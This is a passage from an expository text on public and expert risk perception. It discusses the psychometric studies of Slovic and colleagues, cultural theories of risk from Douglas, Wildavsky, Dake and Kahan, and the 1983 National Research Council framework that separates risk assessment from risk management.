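If the two groups disagreed about how many people reactors were likely to kill, better evidence could in principle resolve the disagreement. More reactor data would not resolve it if they agreed about the deaths but meant different things by "risky". The League members would then be choosing a severity measure, as analysts do, but a different one.

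### Turning opinions into numbers

The research began as a reply to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who asked in 1969 how safe is safe enough. Starr assumed that society had found roughly the right balance between risks and benefits by trial and error, so he looked for the answer in statistics on the risks people already accepted. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein summarize his two main conclusions in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. The first is that the acceptable risk of an activity rises with the cube of its benefit, so people will accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. The second is that, for the same benefit, people will accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives.

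Fischhoff, Slovic and their colleagues doubted Starr's assumptions, so they asked people directly. In 1978 they had 76 League members rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and say how much risk would be acceptable. The members thought most of the current risks were too high, and their ratings of risk had little systematic relationship to their ratings of benefit.

Their approach became known as the psychometric paradigm. A typical study has five steps:

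1. The researchers draw up a list of very different hazards, such as handguns, vaccinations and power mowers.
2. Each participant rates the overall risk of every hazard. In *Rating the Risks*, which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein published in 1979, participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant 20 times as risky.
3. Participants also rate each hazard on a set of qualities. The 1979 study used nine: whether people face the risk voluntarily, how soon it takes effect, how well the people exposed understand it, how well science understands it, whether those exposed can control it, how familiar it is, whether it kills many people at once, how much people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.
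4. The researchers average the ratings and look for qualities that rise and fall together. People who call a hazard voluntary usually also call it controllable and well known, for instance. A statistical technique called factor analysis replaces each such cluster with a single score, or factor.
5. They test how well the qualities or factors predict the overall risk ratings from step 2.

Two factors, "dread risk" and "unknown risk," have turned up repeatedly. Dread risk is high for nerve gas and large dams and low for bicycles. Unknown risk is high for microwave ovens and water chlorination and low for coal mining. Nuclear reactors and DNA technology scored high on both. Slovic and colleagues found that dread risk mattered most to lay people. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier they thought the hazard was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

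### Nuclear power in first place and in twentieth

The 1979 study compared the experts with 95 lay people from three groups: League members and their spouses, college students, and members of the Active Club, a business and professional association. The table gives some of their rankings, with 1 as the riskiest.

| Hazard | League | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
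| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Vaccinations | 30 | 29 | 29 | 25 |

The most famous result, on nuclear power, is not typical. All four groups ranked motor vehicles and smoking near the top and vaccinations near the bottom. The League's ranking of all 30 items has a correlation of about 0.6 with the experts' ranking and about 0.9 with the Active Club's, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The experts ranked X-rays, surgery and swimming as riskier than the lay groups did.

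The researchers then looked for technical estimates of how many Americans each hazard killed per year, and found them for 25 of the 30. The experts' risk ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with these estimates. The correlations for the League, the students and the Active Club were 0.62, 0.50 and 0.56. *Rating the Risks* concludes that the experts treated risk as synonymous with annual deaths.

Lay people evidently did not rate risk by annual deaths. When researchers asked them to estimate those deaths, their answers were somewhat like the technical estimates, but their risk ratings differed from both their own estimates and the experts'. Ignorance of the death rates therefore doesn't fully explain their ratings, since someone who thinks that X kills fewer people than Y may still call X riskier.

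Slovic and his colleagues inferred that "risk" means something broader to the public than to experts. Four things together predicted the average risk ratings of the League members and students: their estimates of deaths in a normal year, their estimates of how much worse a disastrous year would be, their ratings of dread, and their ratings of how likely a mishap was to be fatal. The combined correlation was 0.95, so these four explained about 90 per cent of the variation between the 30 hazards. Chance does not account for this result, because four meaningless predictors would explain about 14 per cent. The experts' ratings had no relationship with any of the nine qualities.

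### Are the extra qualities values?

A broader concept of risk is not necessarily more value-laden. Of the four predictors, only dread is a feeling. The other three are beliefs about how many people will die and how likely an accident is to kill, and each could be true or false.

Voluntariness is the most obviously moral quality on the list, since many people think it is worse to impose a danger on someone than to let them choose it. But its correlation with judged risk was only −0.05 across the 30 hazards. This doesn't refute Starr, whose claim was about which risks people accept. Someone can, without contradiction, judge a voluntary and an involuntary risk to be the same size and tolerate only the voluntary one.

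Factor analysis can hide this difference between facts and values. In a later study with 18 qualities, people considered the hazards that scored low on dread risk voluntary and fair, but also easy to reduce, unlikely to be fatal and unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. A high score therefore mixes moral complaints with factual beliefs, so its ability to predict judged risk doesn't show which of them is responsible.

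Some of the public's reaction to accidents also looks like reasoning from evidence. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which 21 women rated ten imaginary accidents, including one in which a bus skidded on ice and 27 people died, and another in which the steering failed in a new model of car and three people died. The women's ratings of suffering and grief depended mainly on the number of deaths. Their ratings of how worrying an accident was, and how much effort should go into preventing another, depended more on whether it revealed something new about the hazard. The bus accident revealed little, since people already know that buses skid on ice, but the steering failure suggested that every car of that model might have the same defect.

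A person who cares only about the number of deaths could agree with these women, because three deaths can be evidence of many more to come. In a second study, 78 students rated how strongly an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning about each of 30 hazards. Dread risk and unknown risk together predicted these ratings very well, with a correlation of 0.92. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody immediately, but it led to stricter regulation and higher costs throughout the nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues say this happened because the public took the accident as a sign that engineers did not understand reactors well enough to control them.

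### Or do people just get the probabilities wrong?

A competing interpretation is that the public and the experts have much the same concept of risk, but the public applies it badly. The instructions in *Rating the Risks* give this some support. For example, the paper instructed participants to include deaths from collisions with bicycles and pedestrians in motor vehicle fatalities. If the task was to judge the danger of death, an answer that does not correspond to the number of deaths looks like a mistake.

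There is plenty of evidence for such mistakes, much of it from the same psychologists. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports studies in which students and League members judged how often 41 causes of death occurred in the United States. They usually knew which causes were most and least common, but they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, when stroke killed about 11 times as many.

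Slovic and colleagues attribute these errors largely to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. News coverage may provide the examples. Two American newspapers on opposite coasts ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Even after the researchers allowed for the true death rates, people's estimates correlated with the number of deaths reported in each paper (0.89 for one and 0.85 for the other). The correlations could also arise because editors print what their readers already worry about.

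The wording of a question can greatly change people's answers. People who estimated how many of every 100,000 flu patients would die gave an average of 393. Others were told that 80 million people catch flu in a normal year and estimated the total number of deaths. Their average answer was equivalent to 6 per 100,000. These averages differ by a factor of more than 60, so they can't both reflect a settled judgement about flu.

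Nuclear power is the strongest case for the rival reading. Almost 40 per cent of the participants in *Rating the Risks* expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than 25 per cent expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 early deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. *Rating the Risks* concedes that the potential for disaster explains much or all of the gap between nuclear power's risk rating and its annual death toll.

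A rough calculation shows how much a mistake of this kind could explain. Suppose a League member expects one reactor accident every 50 years, with 100,000 deaths. That averages 2,000 deaths a year, more than a million times the figure implied by the Reactor Safety Study for its worst accident. But cars were killing about 50,000 Americans a year, 25 times as many as she expects from reactors, and the League ranked nuclear power as riskier than motor vehicles. Even an accident that killed a million people every 50 years would average only 20,000 deaths a year, less than half the number killed by cars.

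So unless League members also greatly underestimated road deaths, they can't have been ranking hazards by expected deaths alone, even on their own very pessimistic estimates. They may have given extra weight to deaths that happen all at once, as someone does by using an exponent above 1. They may also have been counting other harms, since opponents of nuclear power told researchers they expected irreparable environmental damage over a vast area. Both are value judgements, made in addition to a factual disagreement about the size and probability of the accident.

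The public's attitude to X-rays is harder to explain as a difference in values. Like nuclear power, X-rays involve radiation and, according to Slovic and colleagues, carry similar risks of cancer and genetic damage, but people don't dread them and often underestimate their danger. The researchers suggest that people associate reactors with nuclear weapons. Engineers can correct someone who concludes from this association that a power station could explode like a bomb, but if it only makes someone uneasy, there is no factual claim to correct.

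### What the averages hide

Nearly all the strong correlations in this research come from averaging everyone's ratings of each hazard and then comparing the hazards with one another. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, a prominent critic, argues that this makes the qualities appear to explain more of people's judgements than they do.

Average ratings can look orderly even when each person's answers are mostly noise. Suppose that only a fifth of the variation in each person's survey ratings comes from differences between hazards that everybody perceives alike, and the rest comes from personal quirks. When researchers average 95 people's ratings, the quirks largely cancel out, and the shared part makes up about 96 per cent of the variation in the averages.

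Slovic and colleagues had tested their own theory for this weakness. They checked, for each hazard separately, whether those of the 95 lay people who dreaded it more also judged it riskier.

| Quality | Correlation with judged risk, comparing average ratings of 30 hazards | Correlation comparing individuals (mean for 30 hazards) | Correlation comparing individuals (nuclear power only) |
|---|---|---|---|
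| Likely to be fatal | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Voluntariness | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Desire to reduce the risk | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Dread accounts for about 46 per cent of the variation when the correlation is 0.68, and about 4 per cent when it is 0.19. The researchers called the result "modest support" for applying their theory to individuals.

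The figures are lower partly because careless answers and differences in people's willingness to use extreme numbers obscure the correlations. Too little disagreement can have the same effect. If all 95 people had dreaded nuclear power equally, dread could not have explained any difference between them, however much it contributed to their fear. A 1982 study by Gardner and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting people who were likely to disagree. Its 367 participants included members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, as well as Rotary Club members, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. It found many of the same relationships when comparing individuals' views of nuclear power.

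The weakness still matters for the comparison with experts. The averages can explain differences between hazards, such as why the public finds reactors more frightening than bicycles. There is much less evidence that dread or catastrophic potential explains why two people, such as an engineer and a League member, disagree about reactors.

Other researchers have repeated the work with different methods. Johnson and Tversky asked people to rate 18 hazards, including diseases and natural disasters, on a list of qualities and found similar factors. The pattern changed when people instead judged how similar the hazards were to one another. For example, they judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the listed qualities were very different. Slovic and colleagues concluded that there is "no universal cognitive map" of risk.

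### How expert were the experts?

The claim that experts equate risk with deaths rests heavily on the 15 people in the 1979 study. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared expert and lay judgements. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic characteristics known to correlate with judgements of risk. If the experts in a study are mostly middle-aged men and half the lay people are young women, a difference between the groups may be due to age and sex rather than training.

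Rowe and Wright found that the studies were too poor to support the usual conclusion that experts and the public judge risk differently. Better studies might still support it, so the finding doesn't show that the two groups agree. But it does undermine any argument that assumes they differ, whether the conclusion is that the public has a richer concept of risk or that the public should defer to experts.

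Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) report in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments* that only one earlier study had tested whether experts judged the size of risks better than lay people did. It was the study of the same 15 experts, who came from a mixture of fields. Their ratings were closer to the annual death figures than the lay people's were. But for nuclear power and fossil-fuel plants, those figures were uncertain technical estimates, so agreement with them may show only that the experts knew and trusted their colleagues' work.

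Wright and colleagues compared university students with insurance underwriters, who judge risks professionally. Both groups were quite good at ranking potentially fatal events by likelihood. The researchers questioned the common-sense assumption that expert risk assessors are better than laypeople at judging how large a risk is.

Experts who have to go beyond their data also make some of the same mistakes as everyone else. Slovic and colleagues gave car mechanics with about 15 years' experience a diagram of reasons a car might not start. When the researchers removed several major causes, the mechanics, like lay people, barely noticed how much was missing. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that he thought had a 50 per cent chance of containing the correct height, and none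 of the seven ranges did.

Experts also disagree with one another. In *Intuitive toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) surveyed toxicologists and lay people about chemicals and found large differences between the two groups, but also differences among toxicologists in industry, universities and government. Many estimates of cancer risk assume that animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on human health, and the toxicologists were sharply divided over whether they can.

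The link between experts' views and their employers could have several causes. Companies may hire people who are already relaxed about chemicals, or employees may come to see things as their colleagues do. Scientists in industry and in government may also work with different chemicals and see different evidence. A survey of opinions can't distinguish between these causes, but it does show that experts don't share a single view that could serve as a fixed standard for judging the public's answers.

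### Separating the two kinds of disagreement

A better experiment would hold the facts constant. Slovic and colleagues suggested giving people descriptions of imaginary hazards whose qualities the researchers vary independently. For example, two technologies might each cause an average of ten deaths a year, one through a single accident per decade that kills 100 people and the other through ten accidents a year that each kill one person. Someone who calls the first riskier can't be overestimating the deaths, because the description gives the number. If experts and lay people judged the same descriptions differently, that would be much better evidence of a difference in values than anything in the 1979 rankings. However, people may find such abstract descriptions hard to judge and may answer differently about a real power station. Disagreement of this sort does occur outside the laboratory.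 *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, a chapter in a US National Research Council report, says that experts often disagree with one another and with non-experts about how significant a risk is, even when nobody disputes the facts.

Like the surveys behind DALY weights, such an experiment could show how much weight people give each quality but not how much they should give it, since majorities have held moral views that few people would now defend.

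The list of qualities also influences which values seem to matter. People expressed concern about future generations when researchers asked about them, but nobody brought them up when Earle and Lindell let people describe the dangers of industrial plants in their own words. People may care about their descendants but need reminding, or they may have given the answer that the questionnaire seemed to invite. A regulator who wanted to build the public's values into a definition of risk would have to decide which of these results to believe.

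A high risk rating may express a desire for action rather than a judgement about the size of the risk. In the comparison between individuals, the best predictor of someone's risk rating was how much they wanted society to reduce the risk. This may be because people want action on dangers they think are great. But a participant who dislikes pesticides for another reason, such as distrust of the companies that make them, may also give pesticides a high score because she wants the government to restrict them.

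Slovic and colleagues argue that scientists should not have sole control over the choice of a risk measure, because they have no special insight into what society should value. If an epidemiologist tells League members that they have greatly underestimated deaths from stroke, they should change their estimate. But if they would still rather prevent one disaster than prevent the same number of deaths spread over many years, her training gives her no grounds for correcting them, though she can argue with them as any other citizen could.

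## Do political and cultural commitments decide what people fear?

Psychometric research does little to explain why one American fears nuclear reactors and another doesn't. One explanation, from the cultural theory of risk, is that people focus on dangers when doing so supports the form of social life they favour. If that is right, two people who argue about the size of a risk may really be arguing about how society should be organized.

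### Choosing what to fear

The theory comes from *Risk and Culture* (1982), by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. They began with the fact that nobody can know about every danger or calculate the total risk they face, so everyone has to guard against some dangers and neglect others. In an interview titled *Aaron Wildavsky*, Wildavsky summed up their thesis as "people choose what to fear, to support their way of life".

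A 1982 review in The New York Review of Books describes two of the book's examples. A people in Zaire suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites, but worried chiefly about barrenness, bronchitis and lightning. The Hima of Uganda, who herded cattle and lived on dairy products, believed that anyone who ate vegetables and then drank milk would contaminate the cows. This belief prevented the farmers living among them from keeping cattle, which protected the Hima's control of the herds.

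Beliefs about danger can support a group in this way because people restrict and blame those who seem to put others at risk. Douglas and Wildavsky thought American environmental groups worked similarly. A voluntary group of equals can easily fall apart because nobody has the authority to settle disputes. Its members are more likely to stay together if they believe that a corrupt outside world threatens everyone with irreversible harm, and industrial pollution fits that belief well. In the interview, Wildavsky imagined a grocer who ruins his rival by spreading a rumour that the rival's sour cream causes cancer. He thought opponents of corporate capitalism were doing much the same to corporations.

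### Grid and group

Mary Douglas classified ways of life on two dimensions. "Group" is how far people belong to bounded groups that shape their choices. "Grid" is how much rules and roles imposed from outside, such as those based on age, sex or rank, limit what they can do. Combining high and low values of each gives four ways of life. The table follows *Integrating Sociological and Psychological Approaches to Public Perceptions of Environmental Risks* (Marris, Langford and O'Riordan, 1996).

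| Way of life | Grid | Group | Main dangers | View of nature | Preferred way to manage risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | High | High | Crime and other threats to social order | Forgiving, except for occasional disasters | Expert committees and universal standards |
| Egalitarianism | Low | High | Nuclear power, pollution, irreversible or unfair harm | Fragile | Public participation |
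| Individualism | Low | Low | Regulation and other limits on free exchange | Very forgiving | Cost-benefit analysis |
| Fatalism | High | Low | No particular danger, since harm is a matter of luck | Random | Accepting what others decide |

If the theory is correct, the expert committees and cost-benefit analysis used in technical risk assessment are not neutral ways to settle an argument between the four groups, because each is the method that one of the groups already prefers, as the last column shows.

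### Dake's questionnaire

Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, was the first to test the theory with numbers. He used two surveys of residents of San Francisco and Oakland, and published his main results in 1990 and 1991. Agreeing that the world needs a "fairness revolution", for example, raised a person's score for egalitarianism, and agreeing that the law embodies eternal justice raised their score for hierarchy. Dake compared these scores with how seriously people took 36 problems facing society.

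The results broadly matched the theory. Egalitarians worried more about technology and the environment, hierarchists about social deviance, and individualists about the economy. But the correlations were modest, and people who scored high on hierarchy also tended to score high on individualism, so the two were hard to tell apart.

In later studies, people rated risks directly, and the scales predicted their ratings poorly. Marris and colleagues surveyed 131 residents of Norwich, England, about 13 risks. Cultural scores explained at most 14 per cent of the variation in people's ratings of any one risk, while the qualities used in psychometric research explained up to 50 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to cultural theory, because asking whether someone dreads nuclear power is close to asking how risky they think it is. The cultural questions are about less closely related matters,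 such as whether wealth should be shared more equally.

Cultural scores predicted fear only weakly in *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France* (Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris, 1998), which asked a representative sample of 1,022 people about 20 risks. The scores explained about 3 per cent of the variation in fear of a risk on average, and at most 6.3 per cent, for terrorism. The highest correlation was 0.20, between hierarchy and fear of terrorism. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of that size means that about 56 per cent of the more hierarchical half of the population would fear terrorism more than the typical person does, compared with 44 per cent of the less hierarchical half.

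Sjöberg, the critic of psychometric research, tested whether the European results were weak because Dake's statements did not suit other countries. He gave the original American scales to 141 members of a church organization in Fresno, California. His *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (1998) reports that the scales explained an average of 9.3 per cent of the variation in concern about Dake's 36 problems, but only 3.4 per cent of the variation in ratings of 51 risks. Ordinary measures of political attitudes explained almost as much (7.1 and 2.7 per cent). Sjöberg concluded that the most likely explanation was that cultural theory "simply is wrong".

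He explained 48 per cent of the variation in risk ratings with three other predictors: trust in officials, general dissatisfaction with life, and what he called sensitivity to risk. But he measured sensitivity by averaging each person's ratings of all the other risks, and in one version he included their ratings of society's problems. The result therefore largely shows that people who give high ratings to most hazards also give a high rating to the next one, and it doesn't explain why some people worry more than others.

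### How much of the theory survives?

The surveys gave more support to the theory's predictions about who fears what than to its claim that worldview matters a great deal. In France, egalitarians worried more than other people about every industrial hazard on the list, and hierarchists worried more about terrorism and city crime. Sjöberg found the same pattern of correlations as Dake, about 15 years later and in a very different sample. But some predictions failed. Individualism was almost unrelated to the French ratings, and egalitarians also worried more about AIDS, drugs, tobacco and alcohol, which the theory doesn't clearly predict.

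Marris and colleagues emphasized the highest percentage of variation that cultural scores explained, while Sjöberg emphasized the average. The average is usually the fairer test, because almost any theory looks good when judged by its best result out of dozens. But cultural theory makes no obvious prediction about some hazards, such as accidents in the home, and including them in the average understates how well the theory explains the hazards it does apply to.

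Defenders of the theory have also questioned whether a questionnaire can test it. Mary Douglas argued that surveys of individuals would always miss the social factors that matter. In another version of the theory, people's outlook changes as they move between institutions, so someone could be a hierarchist at work and an egalitarian in a housing cooperative. This might be why Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1998), in *A Quantitative Test of the Cultural Theory of Risk Perceptions*, could clearly assign only 32 per cent of their Norwich participants to one of the four types. Brenot and colleagues likewise said they had tested Dake's questionnaire and not the theory itself.

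If surveys can't count against the theory, as this defence holds, they can't support it either, so its supporters must rely on field studies and historical examples. The New York Review of Books called the book's evidence "a rich and inviting collection of anecdotes" and its theory poorly tested.

However, the surveys do not test one part of Douglas and Wildavsky's original argument, their claim about whole societies rather than individuals. If everyone in a country ignored the same danger because noticing it would threaten the country's institutions, a survey of that country would find no differences between people for culture to explain.

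### Measuring the same thing twice

Some of the higher correlations may be circular. Three of the eight statements on Dake's egalitarianism scale call something "a very serious problem in society today": racial injustice, the misuse of scientific and expert knowledge, and US interference in foreign affairs. All three are also among the 36 problems that people rated. In Sjöberg's sample, egalitarianism correlated at 0.59 with concern about racial injustice and at 0.36 with concern about dangers from technology. The first correlation partly reflects people giving similar answers to nearly the same question.

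The law professor Dan Kahan and his collaborators revised the theory, calling their version cultural cognition, and developed new scales for it. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan objects that Dake's separate scales allowed someone to be both a strong hierarchist and a strong egalitarian, and the original theory makes no clear prediction about what such a person will fear. Kahan instead uses one scale that runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism and another that runs from individualism to communitarianism, so each person has a single position on each. Answers within each scale are also more consistent with one another than in many studies that used Dake's scales.

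Kahan measures hierarchy and egalitarianism with questions about women's rights, discrimination, family roles and the distribution of wealth. None of them mentions pollution or technology, so if the scale predicts people's fear of reactors, respondents aren't just repeating an answer. The individualism scale is more open to the charge of circularity because it includes the statement that government regulations are "almost always a waste of everyone's time and money". A correlation can't distinguish people who think a pollutant is harmless because they dislike regulation, as the theory claims, from people who dislike regulation because they think officials exaggerate such dangers.

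Cultural cognition also explains more of the psychology. Douglas and Wildavsky explained how a belief could be useful to a group, but that doesn't explain how a particular person comes to hold it. Kahan and his colleagues suggest that people find it easier to believe that an activity they admire is safe than that it is dangerous. People also tend to trust those who share their values, and so hear about risks mainly from sources with the same leanings.

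### White men and risk

Many American surveys have found that white men worry less about a wide range of hazards than women and minorities do. The difference remains among people with the same education, so ignorance of science is a poor explanation for it. Women's role as carers cannot explain why black men's risk ratings are similar to women's.

Earlier research had traced the difference between white men and everyone else to about a third of white men, who rated risks as very low. If that third rates a hazard at 20 out of 100 and other white men rate it at 50, like everyone else, the average for white men is 40, but it would be misleading to say that white men in general are less worried.

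In *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (2005), a draft of a study published in 2007, Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested whether worldview explains this pattern. They surveyed 1,800 Americans by telephone about the risks of environmental pollution, guns and abortion. They report that sex and race made a difference only in combination with particular worldviews. The most sceptical white men were hierarchical and individualistic.

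Kahan and colleagues attribute this to anxiety about status. Men with traditional views may owe much of their standing to industry, the military or hunting, so a claim that factories or guns are dangerous also threatens the respect they receive. Women with traditional views are more likely to owe their standing to motherhood and family life, so men and women who share a worldview may be defensive about different hazards. Anxiety about status would also explain why hierarchical and individualistic people, though less fearful of some hazards, tend to see more danger than others do in vaccinating girls against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer.

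The survey is good evidence that the white male effect is not a uniform difference between the sexes or races. It is weaker evidence about the motive, because it measured people's worldviews, not their anxiety about status. Kahan and colleagues acknowledged that several psychological and social mechanisms could connect worldview with judgements of risk, and that it would take more research to identify the right ones.

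### Are experts exempt?

People who know more about a subject may still judge it partly by their politics. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, studied leadership groups and argued that concern about new technology was partly a substitute for broader criticism of American society. According to Sjöberg, two measures of ideology explained more than 40 per cent of the variation in these groups' views of nuclear risk. In his own sample, political attitudes explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in concern about nuclear energy. He suggests that the elites, who ranged from military leaders to liberal journalists, disagreed more than the public did, and that the earlier study may have measured risk in a more political way. The 40 per cent figure excludes nuclear scientists, so it shows that politics can influence the views of educated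 and influential people but leaves open whether the same is true of specialists.

Kahan and colleagues cite several studies in which male and female scientists who specialize in risk assessment judged risks differently, as men and women in the general public do. The toxicologists in the previous section were also divided partly by employer. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that worldviews influence scientists as well as the public, particularly when scientists work at the limits of their expertise. On this view, an engineer's politics should have little effect on the failure rate she calculates from 20 years of valve records, but could have much more effect on her estimate for a reactor that hasn't been built.

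### A belief's cause and its truth

Even if culture determines what people fear, an estimate of risk can be objective in the sense of being testable. This is true even if nobody would have made the estimate without a political motive. An environmentalist who first suspected a factory because she dislikes corporations can still be right that its chimney emits benzene, and someone who admires the company can check by measuring the air.

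A motive can still affect how much we should rely on someone's word. If the grocer would have spread the rumour whether or not the cream was dangerous, his claim is not evidence either way. The same is true of an industrialist who would have called his factory harmless whatever it emitted. Cultural theory therefore gives us a reason to look for independent evidence about both sides' claims, rather than to dismiss the side that is worried.

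The New York Review of Books complained that Douglas and Wildavsky gave too little weight to evidence of physical danger. The review noted that cows don't generally get sick when a herder eats vegetables, but most industrial pollutants do cause discomfort or disease. It also mentioned a liquefied gas plant on an island in the Thames. A British government report in 1978 put the chance of a single accident there killing more than 1,500 people at 1 in 1,000 per year, and the reviewer asked whether anyone needed sociology to explain why people were scared.

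The theory is more convincing as an account of which hazards get assessed. Suppose two chemicals each kill 50 people a year, but only one is the target of a campaign. The government pays for a study of that chemical, and the study correctly estimates 50 deaths. Nobody studies the other. The published figure is accurate, but a reader who compares official estimates will think that one chemical is dangerous and never consider the other. Repeating the study more carefully wouldn't correct this, because the omission happened before the study began.

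Something like this may have happened with risk analysis. According to the review, popular agitation about environmental risks became widespread in the United States around 1965, and the profession developed in response to a fairly narrow set of public fears, such as cancer and nuclear meltdown. Chauncey Starr, whose 1969 paper on acceptable risk is often treated as the start of the field, was by 1982 vice-chairman of a research institute financed by electricity companies. His position may help to explain why he studied some questions and not others, though it is not evidence that his figures were wrong.

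Douglas and Wildavsky admitted a bias towards established institutions and recommended that society rely on adaptable institutions to cope with unknown dangers. The reviewer thought their analysis supported the opposite conclusion equally well. If institutions tend to overlook the dangers that would embarrass them, a society may need protest groups to bring new hazards to its attention in time.

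## Can the value choices be separated from the calculation?

Officials have long hoped to keep values out of risk estimates by leaving the calculation to scientists and the value choices to someone who answers to the public. The usual American version comes from the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often called the Red Book. Congress had asked for the study after bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances. Some critics feared that policy was distorting the science and proposed taking risk assessment away from the regulatory agencies. The study committee included a trade union's health expert, a chemical company employee and Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind *Rating the Risks*.

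### The 1983 division

The committee left the choice of policy, including judgements about acceptable risk and reasonable cost, to risk management. Risk assessment had up to four steps:

1. In hazard identification, assessors determine whether a substance causes a particular health effect, such as cancer.
2. In dose-response assessment, they estimate how the probability of the effect changes with the dose.
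3. In exposure assessment, they measure or estimate people's exposure to the substance.
4. In risk characterization, they combine the dose-response and exposure estimates to work out how many people will suffer the effect, and they describe the uncertainty.

In its own history of the subject, EPA says that it has built the report's principles into its practice ever since.

The committee accepted that policy could enter the four steps. Assessors seldom have all the data they need, so they have to fill the gaps with inferences, which the committee called "inferential bridges". The committee listed 25 points in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment where assessors may have to choose between several plausible options. For example, they must decide whether benign tumours count as evidence of cancer, and whether to use data from all the species tested or only from the most sensitive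 one.

Some of these choices greatly affect the result. In one study, scientists used three models to estimate how much of a nitrosamine, a type of chemical, would cause cancer in one rat in a million. The answers were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, so the highest was 90 times the lowest. As with dioxin, experiments can't easily settle which model is right. Even the largest animal study on record, with 24,000 animals, was designed to find only the dose that causes tumours in an extra 1 per cent of animals.

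The committee called choices of this kind "risk assessment policy", to distinguish them from the social and economic policy involved in risk management. It acknowledged that a scientist's choice can mix fact, experience and personal values that are hard to separate. The scientist may see the choice as a scientific judgement, while an official sees it as a decision about how cautious to be. The 1983 division therefore leaves values in both assessment, where they affect the estimate, and management, where they affect what to do about it. The committee's list of questions for the fourth step of assessment includes which groups should be "the primary targets for protection", which no toxicologist could answer from data.

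### Choosing the assumptions in advance

The committee rejected the proposal to move risk assessment to a separate organization. The main problem was a lack of data, which a new office would not supply, and assessors outside the agencies would respond more slowly to the agencies' needs. Instead, the committee wanted agencies to explain each choice in writing, have independent scientists review major assessments, and follow common guidelines that settled many of the choices beforehand.

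A guideline might specify, for example, which model to use for low doses. This makes it harder for an agency to use a cautious model for a chemical it wants to restrict and a lax one for a chemical it wants to leave alone.

But officials who choose a method in advance can't always tell how cautious it will be. Suppose treated rats have slightly more tumours than untreated rats in each of five organs, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The difference in total tumours may be significant, so combining them is the cautious method. If the treated rats instead have a clear excess of liver tumours and no consistent pattern elsewhere, combining the tumours could hide the excess. Partly for such reasons, the committee wanted guidelines to leave room for unusual evidence. Leaving that room is sensible, but it gives some of the judgement back to the assessor.

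### Deciding what to assess

Someone has to decide what to assess before any of the four steps can begin. The Council's later report *Understanding Risk* (1996) gave this decision much more attention. It describes a dispute in Chester, Pennsylvania, a city of about 40,000 people, many of them poor and African American. Chester already had two oil refineries, a rubbish incinerator and several toxic waste sites when someone proposed a plant there to clean contaminated soil. The state offered to assess the additional health risk from the new plant. Community representatives objected that the city already had more than its share of pollution, and EPA's regional office agreed to assess the city's pollution as a whole.

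An assessment of the risk a plant adds and an assessment of residents' total risk could both be accurate and still leave very different impressions. If residents already faced a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1,000 and the plant added 1 in a million, the added risk would be tiny but the total would be high. Neither figure shows which risk the state should consider when it decides whether to allow the plant.

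Deciding what to assess can also depend on disputed facts. When California sprayed the insecticide malathion to get rid of the Mediterranean fruit fly, analysts concentrated on the spray's health risks to residents. The state assumed that the flies had arrived recently on infested fruit and that spraying would eradicate them. Some critics argued that the flies were already breeding in California, so spraying couldn't eradicate them and the state should consider biological control. If the critics were right, an assessment of only the spray's health risks, however accurate, would have left out one of the main alternatives.

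The 1996 committee recommended combining analysis with deliberation from the start. Scientists, officials and the people affected would discuss which options and harms to study, which measures to use and which assumptions to make. The committee wanted people to make these choices openly before the analysis began, though it did not think every option deserved a detailed study.

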